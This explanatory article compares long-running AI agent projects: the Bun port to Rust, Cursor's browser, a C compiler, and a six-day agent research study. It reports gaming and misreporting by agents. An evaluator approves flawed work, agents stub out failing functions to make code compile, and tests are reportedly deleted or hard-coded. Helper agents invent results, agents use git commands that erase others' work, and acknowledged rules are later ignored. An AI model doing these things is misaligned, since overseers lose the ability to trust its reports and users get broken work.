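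A separate evaluator agent still found gaps in the app. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything. Anthropic uses a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment because at first it would find real problems and then justify approving the work anyway.

### Three projects in figures

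The three largest software projects with detailed first-hand accounts are a port of Bun, a browser and a C compiler. Jarred Sumner describes the port in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, describes the browser in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes the compiler in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The table reports the developers' own claims, except for some of the browser's defects.

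| | Bun port | Cursor's browser | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | January 2026 | published February 2026 |
| Duration | 11 days | close to a week | two weeks |
| Agents at once | up to about 64 | hundreds, with a peak of about 2,000 | 16 |
| Sessions | about 50 workflows, each with many agents | not stated | nearly 2,000 |
| Tokens written | 690 million | trillions, including tokens read | 140 million |
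| Cost | about $165,000 | not stated | just under $20,000 |
| Human involvement | one engineer monitored the agents and corrected their instructions | engineers designed the harness and prompts | one researcher designed the harness and tests |
| Test of success | Bun's existing test suite | no test results in Lin's account | compiler test suites, and building Linux and other programs |
| Known defects | 19 regressions, since fixed | visible rendering errors | needs GCC for part of Linux, produces slow programs |

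The figure of 2,000 agents at the peak comes from the programmer Simon Willison's interview with the browser's engineer. According to Willison, the engineer believed the agents were then making thousands of commits an hour.

### Porting Bun

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory-management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in the project's success.

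Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. These two files gave all the later agents the same rules.

In a trial on three files, one agent translated each file, two others looked for bugs in separate contexts, and a fourth applied the corrections. The agents then translated all 1,448 files. None of the code worked at first. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness grouped by file so that many agents could fix them in parallel. The agents then fixed failing tests the same way. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and the Linux version passed every test a day and a half later.

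Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, and some of his corrections were essential. Within about two minutes of the start of the full run, agents sharing a folder began to use git commands that could hide or erase each other's unfinished work, so he had Claude forbid those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. He changed the instructions again and told the reviewing agents to reject long comments that excused a workaround.

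The finished port passed Bun's tests on every platform, including 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he personally checked that the tests were running. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port, though nobody tested this.

One of the 19 known regressions looks like a failed handover. The port set the size of a storage block to a temporary value of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right one. No agent did so, the tests didn't catch the omission, and the placeholder was still there after the merge. It reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

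Some outside evidence supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic has released the port to users. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This doesn't show how many bugs remain in the port.

### Building a compiler and a browser

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for C, without internet access. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment and claimed a task by adding a file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced one to choose another. When an agent finished a task, it merged its code and removed the file, and the harness started a new session. The new session had no memory of the project, so Carlini had the agents keep README and progress files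 up to date.

Carlini didn't direct the agents' daily work, but he stepped in when their environment stopped giving them useful feedback. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks for each change. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

He solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were probably fine. If it didn't, the harness moved some of them to GCC and tried again. If one of 1,024 files were faulty, halving the number of suspects with each build would find it in ten builds. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed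 together, and finding those required another method.

The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines. Carlini reports that it can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. However, it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with all optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all of them off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking existing functions. This suggests the agents were close to the limit of what they could maintain, though the difficulty of the code could be as much the cause as lost context.

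The compiler has had a more independent review than the other two projects. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler software LLVM and Clang, read the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation", as Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler*.

Cursor's browser project went through three ways of coordinating agents. Lin first let agents with equal status claim tasks through a shared file, with a lock to prevent conflicts. The agents spent so much time waiting for the lock that 20 of them did the work of two or three. Lin then replaced the lock with a more permissive system, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Finally, Lin divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. After each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh.

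Cursor's AI agents wrote over a million lines of code for a browser. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*. In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explained that Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser and expected the code to have flaws.

Outside assessments are mixed. A post by Willison, reproduced in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describes the browser rendering Google's homepage mostly correctly, but with wrongly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. embedding-shape, in *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents*, criticised Cursor for implying success without enough evidence. The project is good evidence that hundreds of agents can add to the same code for a week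 without bringing work to a halt, but much weaker evidence that they can build a reliable browser.

### Why existing tests help

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version the same way they checked the Zig version. A test suite like this reduces how much an agent needs to remember. If the agent breaks a function, a failing test shows that something is wrong, even if the agent doesn't know why the function was written. A new session can also work through the list of failing tests without knowing the project's history.

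Tests also let agents fix errors before other work depends on them. In Miranda's model of a system that can recover from errors, this raises the chance of recovery at each step. Where no test exists, a reference program can serve the same purpose, as GCC did for the Linux kernel.

Willison had predicted that existing conformance suites, which test whether a browser follows web standards, would be the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. Cursor's agents had a similar advantage when they moved the company's own editor from one interface library to another. They worked for over three weeks, made hundreds of thousands of edits and passed the company's automatic checks, but Lin added that the result still needed careful review.

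But tests protect only the behaviour that they check. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but the agents porting Bun to Rust used a kind of assertion that Rust leaves out of release builds. They put a necessary update inside one, so a feature of Bun's development server worked in debug builds but sometimes failed in the version that users ran. Agents may also pass a test without doing the work it was meant to check. Carlini wanted the tests to be nearly perfect because otherwise Claude would "solve the wrong problem".

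### Days of work and hours of context

*Long-running Agents* distinguishes long-horizon reasoning, in which a model keeps track of many dependent steps, from long-running execution, in which the software just keeps running for hours or days. Long-running execution depends mostly on the harness.

The compiler project lasted two weeks, but no agent had to remember two weeks of work. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, for a total of 5,376 hours, the average session lasted less than three hours. On average, an agent wrote about 70,000 tokens and contributed about 50 lines to the final program per session.

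Sumner doesn't give the number of separate contexts, but the average Zig file had only about 370 lines. If the full run used the same four roles per file as the trial, the first translation alone took nearly 6,000 assignments. METR doesn't count many short jobs as one long task, so these projects don't show a time horizon of weeks or months. Unlike in the million-move Tower of Hanoi, though, each agent had to decide which parts of a large codebase mattered to its task.

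Elapsed time can also exaggerate coherence because an agent may spend much of it waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It may wait two days for a manager's approval and three weeks for delivery, with only short bursts of activity in between. The software can save the result of every step so that a crash doesn't end the run, but it would save bad decisions too.

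In February 2026, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* reported customer projects that ran for 25 to 52 hours. The agents proposed much larger code changes than ordinary agents did, and users accepted them about as often. This is encouraging, but users chose the tasks, and accepting a change doesn't prove it is correct. Cursor had several agents check each other's work because even leading models often lost track of what they were doing or stopped halfway. For the browser, Lin still needed "periodic fresh starts" to counter drift and tunnel vision. The developers with the longest runs therefore avoid keeping one agent going throughout.

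### Gorman's objection

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that long unattended runs seem to succeed because nobody notices they have failed. An agent makes a mistake, reports success and continues, and later work builds on the mistake. Gorman calls this "silent failing". He says agents delete failing tests or write code that returns only the answer a test expects, and he knows of no corroborated case of reliable long-horizon autonomy.

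His post gives no failure rates, but it links to a round-up of research and industry figures that he published in August 2026. He also says that mutation testing usually reveals a high probability that the code is broken. Mutation testing introduces small faults into the code, such as changing "less than" to "greater than", and checks whether the tests fail. If they still pass, they would miss a real fault of that kind. The method therefore measures how good the tests are, and poor tests don't show whether the original code is faulty.

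Gorman's examples are the browser and the C compiler, which he says "didn't work". That is too strong for the compiler if Carlini's results are right, and Lattner's review also contradicts it. The description fits the browser better, although the browser did display pages. Neither developer hid the defects. Gorman's claim is easier to defend if "work" means being able to replace an existing program, since Carlini himself says the compiler can't yet replace an existing one.

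Bun is the strongest counterexample to the general claim that large agent projects fail, because people now use the result. But Sumner was supervising the agents, and he noticed when they filled the code with stubs. Gorman would call this a silent failure, and without Sumner it might have lasted much longer. Carlini shares some of this concern and warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

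### Six days of open-ended research

Automated tests can rarely check the results of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers weren't online, and the researchers who wrote the papers could judge the agents' work in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

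Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. Claude worked on each for up to six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. It used OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and could delegate work to other agents.

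The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and said the evidence didn't support the conclusions. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' early ideas, but dropped them after small tests. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the detector question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then wrote a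 paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and didn't change direction even though it had more than 100 hours left.

More time might not have helped the same agents, since both left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their drafts weren't good enough and identified many of the problems that the paper's authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. But the AI reviewers' verdicts may not have been informative, because all the papers they judged were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would look accurate on such a set.

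Some of this was a loss of coherence. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction. The harness bug also cleared the agent's context 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The researchers doubt that these resets affected the results, since both papers failed in similar ways, but two runs on different questions aren't enough to establish that.

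The larger failure seems to be one of judgement. The agents didn't question their overall approach, and staying consistent with an early decision made that worse. They did keep records for days, and the main agents caught all five cases the researchers found of helpers inventing or misreporting results. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The paper's coauthors disagree about whether to call the failure poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into a belief.

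The evidence is limited because there were only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Some of the lead researchers were also already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. To test whether the harness had caused the mistakes, the researchers repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It found better data but repeated many of them, and it used up its model budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5, the model behind most of the Bun port, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.
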